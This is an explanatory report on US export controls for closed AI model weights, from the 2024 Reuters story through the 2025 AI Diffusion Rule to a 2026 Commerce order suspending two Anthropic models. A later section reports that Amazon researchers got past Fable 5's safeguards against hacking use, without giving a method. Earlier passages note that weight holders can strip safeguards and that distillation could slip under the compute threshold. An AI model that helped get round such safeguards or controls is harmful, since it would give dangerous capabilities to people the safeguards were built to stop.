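# The 2024 Report That the US Weighed Export Controls on Closed AI Models, and What Followed

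## What Reuters reported in May 2024

On 8 May 2024, Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department was considering limits on exporting the most advanced American artificial intelligence (AI) models, to keep them from China and other adversaries. The limits would apply to proprietary models, such as those behind ChatGPT. For two years the United States had been restricting sales to China of the chips used to train such models, but it had no rule written for the models themselves. The plan was at an early stage, and Reuters relied on unnamed sources for every detail. The Commerce Department declined to comment.

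The Commerce Department published a rule of this kind in January 2025 but never enforced it. Judging how far that rule followed from the plan requires knowing what the plan was, and many second-hand accounts of it are unreliable.

### Weights, closed models and export licences

A trained AI model is stored as a file of numbers called weights. Training starts with more or less random weights, which a program adjusts repeatedly so that the model gradually gets better at predicting its training text. For the largest models, this takes thousands of chips and several months, but copying the finished file takes almost no effort. Anyone who has the weights and the model's design can run the model on their own hardware and retrain it for other purposes, and the developer has no practical way to take it back.

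The developer of an open-weight model, such as those in Meta's Llama series, puts the file of weights online for anyone to download. With a closed-weight model, the developer keeps that file on its own servers or those of a cloud company, and customers send questions to the model over the internet and get answers back. A person in Beijing can therefore use a closed American model without any weights leaving the United States, so it is not obvious what "exporting" such a model means.

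The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs US controls on dual-use items, meaning goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. It does so through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). An exporter first looks for the item on a control list, which gives a code and the reasons for control for each entry, and then checks those reasons against the destination country. If the item needs a licence for that country, the exporter applies to BIS, which may grant or refuse it. BIS can also withdraw a licence later. In 2024 it withdrew licences that Intel and Qualcomm had used to sell semiconductors to the Chinese company Huawei, a step that Michael McCaul, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called "long overdue".

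Most commercial goods are not on the list. They fall into a residual class, EAR99, and usually ship without a licence unless the regulations restrict the buyer or the intended use. Most software that its maker has published for anyone to download is not subject to the EAR. In May 2024 the list had no entry for model weights.

### What the sources told Reuters

Newspapers in several countries reprinted the Reuters report. The fullest reprint is the Sri Lankan Daily Mirror's *U.S. eyes curbs on China's access to AI software*, which credits the Japan Times. In the report's central claim, three people "familiar with the matter" told Reuters that the Commerce Department was considering a new regulatory push to restrict exports of proprietary, or closed-source, models.

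Two US officials and another source briefed on the discussions also said Commerce could decide which models to control by using a threshold from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. (Reuters did not make clear whether these were the same three people as before.) The order required developers to report their development plans and test results to Commerce if a model passed a certain amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Reuters did not give the amount, which the order set at 10^26 operations. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is about six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, so a model with a trillion weights would reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens.

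No model was thought to have reached the threshold. Reuters cited Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, as saying that Google's Gemini Ultra was close. A control based on this threshold would therefore have applied, at first, only to models not yet released.

One source said Commerce might settle on a lower compute threshold and combine it with other factors, such as the type of training data or whether a model could design proteins of use in a biological weapon. The executive order already took training data into account, setting a reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the compute threshold "a good temporary measure" until there were better ways to measure a model's capabilities and risks. Jamil Jaffer, a former White House and Justice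 Department official, wanted Commerce to base the control on a model's capabilities and the buyer's intended use instead of compute. The compute test has a large practical advantage because developers can estimate the number before training begins, but compute is only a rough proxy for the capabilities that make a model dangerous.

The list of target countries was the least well-supported part of the report. An apparently early version in the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat names only China, as does the excerpt in Slashdot's *US Eyes Curbs on China's Access To AI Software* (2024), from the morning of 8 May. By the time the Taipei Times ran the story on 10 May, Reuters had added Russia to the opening sentence and included a single source's statement that any new control would "likely" target Russia, China, North Korea and Iran.

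All the sources stressed that Commerce was "far from finalizing a rule proposal". In the usual American procedure a proposal is itself only a draft, on which the public comments before the agency writes a final rule. What Reuters had found was a step before that. (Commerce in the end skipped the proposal stage, and issued the January 2025 rule as an interim final rule.)

Reuters also quoted Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, who said models were "obviously one of the tools" for a government worried about China to consider as a potential chokepoint. He added that whether anyone could turn them into an "export-controllable chokepoint remains to be seen". A chokepoint is a place in a supply chain that every buyer has to pass through and that one government can close. The other reporting gives reasons to doubt that models could become one. Fist estimated that China was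 only about two years behind the United States in AI software, and expected regulators to struggle even to define which models to control. The plan also excluded open models, which Chinese developers already relied on heavily. According to Reuters' *US lawmakers unveil bill to make it easier to restrict exports* (2024), published two days later, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence had said that most Chinese models were built on Llama.

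The only Commerce official named in the report, Alan Estevez, had been talking about open models. *U.S. eyes curbs on the PRC's access to AI software* (2024), The Watch's reprint of the report, notes that Estevez, who oversaw export policy at the department, said in December 2023 that he was looking at options for regulating exports of open-source language models. Reuters did not explain how Commerce went from there to a plan for closed models only. The law was probably a factor, since models that anyone can download are much harder to control.

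The word "weights" appears in none of these reprints, though the 2025 rule named weights explicitly. Reuters wrote of "models", and defined the closed ones as those whose software and training data are "kept under wraps". That definition is slightly off, because the developers of many open-weight models also keep their training data secret. Reuters came closest to naming what would be controlled at the end of the fullest version, which said the measure would affect access to the "back end software" that powers some consumer applications, such as ChatGPT, but not access to the applications themselves. This fits a control on weights quite well, but it leaves unclear whether the measure would cover a foreign company that builds its own product on an American model over the internet and never holds the weights.

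### Were American labs free to sell to almost anyone?

Reuters stated in its own voice that nothing was stopping OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic from selling their models "to almost anyone in the world without government oversight". Taken literally, this is too strong, but it was nearly true for China, the country that mattered most.

Iran and North Korea were already under near-total embargoes, so an American company could not lawfully sell either of them a model, or access to one, without authorisation. A new control would therefore have changed little for these two of the four countries the single source listed. BIS required a licence to send the Russian military anything subject to the EAR. For any country, an exporter needed a licence if it knew that the buyer would use the item to make chemical or biological weapons. American companies also needed a licence to ship to foreign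 organisations on BIS's Entity List, usually whatever the item. Huawei had been on that list since 2019.

The gap was in the rules on China. The special rule on sales to the Chinese military covered only a short list of items, which did not include AI models. A stricter rule applied to Chinese military intelligence. An ordinary company in Shanghai, on no restricted-party list and with no known weapons work, could have bought a closed model's weights without a licence. Most of the existing rules also depended on what the seller knew about the buyer, which is a weak safeguard for a file that the buyer can copy and pass on. BIS had generally not treated using software over a network as exporting it, so these rules restricted remote access less than they restricted transfers of weights.

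The companies' own policies restricted some Chinese access to AI models that the law did not. VOA Learning English's *US Plans to Limit American-made AI Models in China* recounts that OpenAI had not released ChatGPT in mainland China and restricted access from Hong Kong. In December 2023, OpenAI suspended the account of ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, after a press report that the company had used OpenAI's technology to develop its own AI. Chinese engineers still reached OpenAI's services by hiding their network addresses, and companies in Hong Kong could use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Copilot. These routes gave people access to the models, but Reuters gave no example of an American lab selling the weights of a closed model to a Chinese buyer.

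### How the story hardened

Reuters worded its report fairly carefully, but its opening sentence described the administration as "poised to open up a new front", which sounds much firmer than "considering" in the next sentence. Other outlets tended to repeat the firmer wording. Verdict, a technology news site, opened by reporting that the administration "is set to enforce curbs", and only in its third paragraph wrote that Commerce was considering them. It also changed Reuters's "almost anyone" to "any country in the world", which was plainly wrong for Iran and North Korea. StratNews Global, an Indian site, ran the Reuters text under a new headline, *US Plans More Curbs On Core AI Tech Exports To Russia, China*, but kept "considering" in the body.

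Some of the shift to firmer wording began at Reuters, whose follow-up of 10 May summarised its original report as "preliminary plans to impose export controls". The trade publication SC Media dropped "preliminary" when it summarised the follow-up in *Bill seeks stronger export controls on AI models*, stating flatly that the US "plans to impose export controls".

Some coverage also changed what the controls would apply to. Reuters' headline referred to the software *behind* apps like ChatGPT. TweakTown's *US government plans to prevent AI software like ChatGPT getting to China* dropped the word "behind" and described a ban on the app itself, although Reuters had expressly excluded the app and OpenAI was already withholding it from mainland China. The Decoder's *US may regulate export of AI models to China and Russia* kept both "considering" and the exemption for end-user applications in one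 paragraph, though it credited the sources to the Japan Times.

### The ENFORCE Act

On the day the report came out, Republicans McCaul and John Moolenaar and Democrats Raja Krishnamoorthi and Susan Wild introduced a House bill to give Commerce stronger legal authority for this kind of control. Reuters reported that Biden administration officials had helped draft the bill and that it was meant to "bulletproof" future rules against legal challenge. Their involvement suggests that the plan was under serious consideration.

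Unlike the Reuters report, the U.S. Congress' *Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports Act* (2024), or ENFORCE Act, explicitly mentions model weights. It defined a model weight as a numerical parameter that "helps determine the model's outputs in response to inputs", and counted weights as part of an AI system. The Act would have let the President require a licence to export any "covered" system. It set no compute threshold. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, which it had a year to do, a system would have been covered if it performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, or if someone could foreseeably modify it to do so, even if the developer had added safeguards. The examples were substantially lowering the barrier to making weapons of mass destruction, automating the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, and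 evading human control through deception. This is close to what Jaffer had asked for, and it would have left Commerce with the hard job of deciding which models qualified.

The President could also control what Americans did for such systems anywhere in the world. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) gives the example of requiring top labs to carry out security checks before working with labs linked to the Chinese military. *The ENFORCE Act*, by the law firm Snell & Wilmer, points to a precedent in the 2022 chip controls, which already covered some activities of US persons.

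Commerce's need for the bill is less clear than its sponsors claimed. According to the committee's summary, BIS lacked "clear legal authority" over AI systems, but it may still have had arguable authority. The summary also overstates the problem in saying that companies could sell dangerous systems to Chinese firms "with no way for BIS to respond", since BIS could at least have put the buyer on the Entity List.

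The sponsors were also somewhat inconsistent about open models. McCaul told the committee that BIS could control closed systems without "affecting open-source models". But the bill as introduced also amended the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers presidential powers in foreign emergencies and shields informational materials from control. Reuters read that amendment as removing "roadblocks" to controlling open-source AI. The committee changed the bill before passing it, which may partly explain the difference.

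The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the ENFORCE Act by 43 to 3 on 22 May, according to its announcement, *Chairman McCaul's ENFORCE Act Passes Out of Committee with Broad Bipartisan Support* (2024). The bill got no further on its own, and that vote is the last action listed by Open States, which draws on congressional data. Supporters also filed it as an amendment to the annual defence bill, as the law firm Akin noted in *House Armed Services Approves FY25 NDAA with AI Provisions*, but that failed too. When the defence bill passed in December, Sokler, Hecht and colleagues (2024), in *Congress Passes Defense Bill with AI Provisions*, described its AI provisions as the first and probably the only ones of that Congress. Those provisions mostly set up pilot programmes at defence agencies. The ENFORCE Act lapsed when the Congress ended on 3 January 2025. Twelve days later, Commerce nevertheless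 published a rule under the unamended ECRA that controlled the weights of closed models.

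## How the January 2025 rule controlled closed model weights

The January 2025 rule was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS gave companies until 15 May 2025 to comply. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, BIS then told its staff not to enforce the rule, so it can be judged only by its text.

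Most of the rule concerned chips. Companies from the United States and 18 allies could still buy advanced AI chips with little trouble, while China and other countries under a US arms embargo still could not. Every other country got a quota of computing power for 2025 to 2027, with exceptions for small orders and BIS-approved data centres.

For models, BIS added an entry to its control list under export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091. The entry covered the "parameters" of certain closed models, meaning any values a model learns in training, which in practice are its weights. BIS chose the weights because an adversary cannot easily replace them. Developers often publish a model's architecture and supporting code, and rivals can reverse-engineer much of the rest, but producing equally good weights takes thousands of advanced chips, which BIS was already restricting. BIS also argued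 that anyone who holds the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with tasks such as designing a biological weapon.

The rule controlled transfers of model weights but not users' queries. BIS said it was placing "no new restrictions" on applications or on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which a customer's software sends queries to a model. This rule would not have stopped a company in Shanghai from building its product on an American model over the internet, provided the weights stayed where they were. Reuters had left it unclear whether such use would be restricted.

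### Which models the entry covered

The entry did not apply to weights that a developer had published for anyone to download, however large the model. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* describes the exemption the same way. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained on more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It attributed this partly to less computing power and partly to closed developers keeping their algorithmic improvements private. It also concluded that "for now" the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks. Small research groups could use them to study safety, governments could test the dangers themselves, and small companies had built many of the leading translation applications on them.

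The rule set the threshold for controlling closed weights at 10^26 operations of training compute. BIS called compute "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance and said it would consider better measures as they appeared. It chose this number partly because controlling smaller models would have achieved little, since companies already stored them all over the world and foreign developers had comparable ones. It also chose it because the government's technical experts expected the next generation of models, trained with about 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities much easier.

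The number of training operations is usually estimated as 6 × weights × training tokens. For each token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight. A model with 1 trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 operations, and the entry would have covered it. A model with 500 billion weights and the same training text needs 6 × 10^25, too few for the entry to apply.

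This estimate covers only the main training run, but BIS also counted later training such as fine-tuning. A closed model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in its main run and 2 × 10^25 afterwards would have exceeded the threshold. Many large models also use only some of their weights for each token, and the formula should count only those weights. A trillion-weight model that uses 100 billion weights per token needs only 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train on the same 20 trillion tokens, so a model's size alone does not determine whether the entry applies.

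When BIS measured a model's training compute, it did not count collecting and curating training data. A lab could therefore probably have used a controlled model to write training text for a smaller one, a form of distillation, without adding the larger model's compute to the smaller one's total. The lab could then have exported the smaller model's weights freely, even if that model had gained much of the larger one's ability.

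BIS also meant to exempt any closed model weaker than the best open one, since nobody has a reason to steal weights when better ones are free to download. But the note in the entry instead exempts a model trained with fewer operations than are needed to train one as capable as the best open model, judged by a combination of widely used benchmarks. Suppose an efficient open developer reached the top of those benchmarks with 5 × 10^25 operations, and a less efficient closed developer used 1.2 × 10^26 to build something worse. Read literally, the note would not have exempted the closed model, although BIS explained that it should be exempt. An exporter could classify its own model, relying on BIS guidance or on a technical opinion from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or it could ask BIS to decide.

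A company might download an open model, fine-tune it on private data and keep the new weights closed. The total compute for those weights includes the compute the original developer used. BIS therefore left such models out of the entry if the additional training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations, or 25 per cent of the compute needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher. The 25 per cent figure would apply once matching that model took more than 8 × 10^25 operations, and the limit would then rise as the best open model required more compute.

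### Who could receive the weights

The rule required a licence to send covered weights to any country, even when an American company was copying its own model to its own data centre abroad. BIS removed much of this burden with a licence exception, a standing permission that exporters can use without applying.

The exception, called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA), depended mainly on where the recipient or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters. The 19 eligible places were the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and 12 European countries: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden, Norway, Denmark and Finland. The list left out several close American partners, including Poland, Israel and Switzerland.

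eCFR's *License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA)*, the government's online text of the exception, sets two further conditions. The recipient has to be outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, a group that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It also has to store the weights in a facility that meets certain security standards, for which BIS allowed companies until January 2026. With those conditions, the rule would have worked out as follows for a closed model over the threshold.

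| Recipient of the weights | What the exporter would have needed |
|---|---|
| An American company's own data centre in Brazil | No licence, if the storage was secure enough |
| A French company in Paris | No licence, on the same condition |
| A Brazilian company in São Paulo | A licence, which BIS would presume to deny |
| A French company's office in Shanghai | A licence, which BIS would presume to deny |
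| A Chinese company's subsidiary in Berlin | A licence, with some doubt about the presumption |

Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses an application unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. BIS justified this strict policy by noting that anyone can easily copy weights. A terrorist group that obtained them once could have permanent access to all of the model's capabilities, and BIS would have little hope of stopping further copies.

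The Berlin subsidiary's treatment is uncertain because BIS described its policy inconsistently. It first wrote that it would presume denial for every application involving these weights. A few paragraphs later it said it would presume approval for the listed countries, which taken literally would include a Chinese-owned office in Germany. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* applies the presumption of denial to companies whose headquarters, or whose parent's headquarters, are outside the listed countries. That reading seems more likely, since BIS based the licence exception on the parent company's location to stop foreign subsidiaries from passing on controlled items.

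Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. American AI labs employ many foreign researchers, and without a waiver a lab might have needed a licence before letting an Indian engineer in San Francisco work with the weights. BIS waived the new requirement for permanent regular employees of companies based in the listed countries, including the United States. The waiver covered employees of any nationality, including Chinese citizens.

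### Foreign-made weights and cloud training

BIS also claimed authority over some weights that had never been in the United States. It used a foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to foreign-made items produced with American technology or equipment. Suppose a French lab trained a closed model past the threshold in a French data centre, on advanced chips subject to the EAR. BIS treated the data centre as a plant and the chips as major components of it, so the weights fell under the EAR too. The lab could still have used the AIA exception to share them with a German company, but it would have needed a US licence to sell them to an Indian one.

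BIS reasoned that nobody could train a model of this size without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers were using chips made directly with American technology. The law-firm note *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI and Controls on Advanced Computing* points out that the weights stayed under control after fine-tuning or quantization (storing each number less precisely to save memory). They also stayed under control if the developer did the later training on uncontrolled chips. On paper, the rule applied equally to a Chinese lab that had trained a large closed model on chips made directly with American technology, though it is hard to see how BIS would have made the lab comply.

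A foreign-owned company can rent chips in the United States from a cloud provider, train a model there and receive the weights at its American office. The weights have not yet left the country, but the company may then send them to its parent abroad. To address this, BIS added number 28 to its list of red flags, the warning signs that should make an exporter look more closely at a deal. The flag applied when a cloud provider helped to train a model covered by 4E091 for a customer whose headquarters, or whose parent's headquarters, lay outside the listed countries. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer meant to export the model. If so, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. BIS warned that a provider could otherwise be aiding and abetting a violation.

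BIS set a stricter condition for chips abroad than the red flag, which was not a ban. Before receiving any chips under the AIA exception, a buyer had to certify that it would not rent them to companies from outside the listed countries for training covered models, unless BIS agreed. Without some restriction of this kind, a customer who could not buy the weights might have rented the computing power to make its own.

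### Testing the threshold against later models

The control depended on 10^26 operations being a reasonable dividing line. Later evidence suggests that it was too high, at least for one leading developer. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A forum post by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, adds that these counts include the later stages of training, so they are close to what the rule would have counted.

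If the rule had been in force, 4E091 would not have covered most of that year's Claude models. Anthropic would not have needed a licence under that entry to send their weights to an ordinary company in Shanghai. The 2024 plan was meant to close that gap.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, exceeded the threshold, while several versions of the smaller Opus fell below it. If he is right, the rule would still have covered the models that BIS most wanted to control. But Nesov had earlier put the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10^26, and revised his estimate only after Anthropic's disclosure. BIS would therefore have had to rely largely on developers' own figures.

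A fixed threshold also becomes looser as training methods improve. Nesov suggests that methods introduced in 2026 may let a developer get the same result with about a third of the compute. If that guess is right, a model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations would need only 10^26, and one more modest improvement would bring it below the threshold without reducing its abilities. The exemption for weaker closed models would have raised the effective threshold as open models improved, but nothing in the rule would have lowered it automatically. BIS could have issued a new rule with a lower threshold, but it would then have faced its own objection that models of that size were already available abroad.

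### How far the rule matched the Reuters report

The 2024 report was right on the main technical point. Commerce used the 10^26 figure from the executive order, controlled only closed models, and did not restrict consumer applications. It did not adopt the idea of adding the type of training data to the test. BIS discussed the danger of models trained on biological sequences, but the entry did not set a lower threshold for them, although the executive order had.

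Reuters' single source had expected a control aimed at Russia, China, North Korea and Iran, but the rule required a licence for the whole world, with exceptions for favoured countries. BIS justified this by the risk of diversion. Press investigations had found Chinese companies buying restricted chips through subsidiaries in countries where the controls did not apply, and weights are far easier to move than chips. If the control had covered only four countries, a Chinese company could have bought the weights through an office elsewhere. This is a good reason to check who owns the buyer, but a narrower rule could have done that too, by requiring licences for Chinese-owned companies wherever they were, as BIS already did for chips. The stronger argument for a worldwide requirement is that weights can be stolen even from an honest buyer, so BIS would want to check the buyer's security as well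 as its ownership.

That choice would have mainly burdened countries that were neither adversaries nor on the list. BIS believed that developers already kept their most advanced closed weights to themselves, so for China the rule would mostly have turned the companies' existing practice into law. A Swiss bank or an Indian ministry that wanted to run a frontier American model on its own machines, perhaps to keep its data at home, would have needed a licence that BIS had said it would normally refuse.

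## From the May 2025 announcement to the repeal of November 2026

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. An agency normally has to issue a new rule to remove an old one, and BIS did not do so until 19 November 2026. Many later accounts wrongly state that the Trump administration rescinded the rule on the day of the announcement or earlier. Until the repeal, the control on closed model weights stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations but was not enforced. In June 2026, Commerce used other powers to cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, which the rule would not have done.

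### What Commerce announced

In the web version of its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security promised a regulation "formalizing the rescission" and, at some later date, a replacement. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, had already told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. A PDF version dated 12 May stated, more accurately, that Commerce had "initiated" a rescission, where the web version stated that it had "announced" one.

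Commerce argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". These complaints are about the rule as a whole, and they fit the chip quotas best. Commerce gave no separate reason for dropping the control on model weights.

Some accounts misdated the repeal from the start. The law firm Akin titled its note of 13 May *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), although the text correctly reported that Commerce had initiated a rescission. A year later the law professor Alan Rozenshtein wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that Trump "immediately rescinded" the rule on retaking office. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, correctly told clients soon after the announcement that the relevant provisions "still remain unchanged".

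### The replacement that never came

In the government's published agenda of planned rules, BIS wrote that it meant to rescind "portions" of the AI Diffusion Rule (reproduced in Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). That wording left open whether the entry for weights would survive. BIS sent a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March.

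Freifeld, reporting for Reuters, had seen a document describing the draft. Foreign companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed their government to give assurances to the US government. For 200,000 or more, the administration was considering asking the foreign country to invest in American data centres or give security guarantees. A former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreement inside the administration. Freifeld's account covers only chips, so it does not show what BIS intended for model weights.

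Meanwhile, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the May 2025 announcement was itself a rule. If it was, the Congressional Review Act required the agency that issued it to send it to both houses of Congress and the head of GAO before it could take effect, and Congress could then use a special procedure to strike it down.

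GAO answered on 12 May 2026 in decision B-337935, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026). It found that the announcement's planned rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule was not yet final, because Commerce had begun the process but taken none of the steps needed to finish it. Commerce had told GAO that the rule would stay in the Code until the rescission was complete. But GAO held that the announcement's instruction not to enforce the rule was final, and that this instruction was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

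Commerce had replied that it was only telling the public how it would use its enforcement discretion. GAO accepts that agencies may set priorities. It had earlier allowed the Education Department to ease penalties for a year on people who missed student loan payments, since the payments stayed due and interest kept accruing. But Commerce had gone further by treating every licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule as if it no longer existed, for everyone and with no end date. GAO also cited Commerce's own statement that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties", which suggests that the policy was not purely internal.

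GAO cannot compel an agency to act, and BIS continued not to enforce the rule. The decision still created a problem for exporters. The law firm Pillsbury advised them to keep checking their transactions against the rule, noting that the government has five years to pursue a violation of ECRA. A developer that had sent covered weights abroad without a licence could argue that it relied on BIS's announcement, but a later administration might not accept that argument.

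### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

A month after GAO's decision, Commerce restricted a closed model by other means. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards against that use, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to selected partners who defend computer systems.

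On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs the next day from sources on both sides. Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said that in a 1 p.m. call it was given 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

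Lutnick had sent an is-informed letter, a private notice to one company that a given export now needs a licence. It takes effect immediately, without public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, often before issuing a public rule. This one was much broader. Anthropic needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties.

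The letter also covered deemed exports, so it applied inside the United States. A French student in Boston or an Indian engineer at Anthropic's offices counted as a foreign person unless they were a permanent resident, so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model*, called this the first time the government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

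Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. In a second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, Lutnick lifted the requirement for Mythos 5 alone. He lifted it for a list of approved organisations and for the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. But Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, who saw the withdrawal letter, report that Commerce kept the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Those commitments included working with the government on protocols for future models and reporting malicious activity.

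### The government's grounds and Anthropic's objection

Lutnick gave no reasons in the first letter. The fullest public account came from David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar, who wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had found a way to bypass the safeguards separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted model. The administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and according to Sacks, Amodei refused. Sacks said the weakness was serious enough to make a cyber weapon usable, and accused the company of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Other officials called the order a last resort. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that nothing would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix or pause the model instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

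Anthropic replied that the finding was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that the government had supplied only verbal evidence, and that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. It argued that no developer can make safeguards perfect, so a general standard of recalling models over one narrow gap would stop all new releases. Anthropic did not deny that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted the government to do so under a statute, through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts.

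The government and Anthropic were partly judging different things. Since both products run on the same model, the safeguards were all that kept Mythos-level hacking ability from the public, and officials had reason to take any gap seriously. Anthropic looked at what Amazon's researchers had obtained, and on that narrower question the published evidence favours the company. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models identified the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. However, Anthropic ran those tests and chose that reviewer, and the government published no tests of its own.

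Anthropic strengthened the safeguard and reported that the new version blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but refused more harmless requests. It also reported that government researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were already that strong, it is hard to see why the order was necessary, unless officials wanted the wider commitments more than the repair.

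Some observers suspected that a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had motivated the June order. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection, and no published evidence establishes one.

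### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal provisions Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

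Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the second ground some factual basis. But a rule about Chinese and Russian intelligence is an odd reason to require a licence for serving ordinary customers in Canada. Commerce could have argued that an account opened in Toronto can be used from anywhere, much as BIS had cited the risk of diversion to justify its worldwide control on weights, but Lutnick did not explain the choice.

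Both provisions also require an export. For a foreigner in the United States, the EAR require a "release" of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is not a release. In 2016 BIS explained that a release has to reveal the underlying technology, and that a merely theoretical chance of access does not count. Someone using Fable 5 sees its answers but not its weights, design or source code. BIS had taken the same position on cloud services in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June 2026. In January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked that power.

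Commerce had two possible replies. One was that a rival could use the model's answers for distillation, so access would amount to a slow transfer of the model itself. The Harvard essay counters that the EAR exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can sometimes work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not turn a model's answers into a release.

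The other reply, which Rozenshtein raised, is that some answers are controlled technology. The EAR's definition covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which could include tools for cyberattacks, and the user plainly receives the answer. This is a better argument, but it justifies controlling only dangerous answers, not harmless ones such as recipes. To defend a ban on all access, Commerce would have had to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not block dangerous answers, which was the point in dispute. Lutnick's letter also named the models and did not mention particular outputs.

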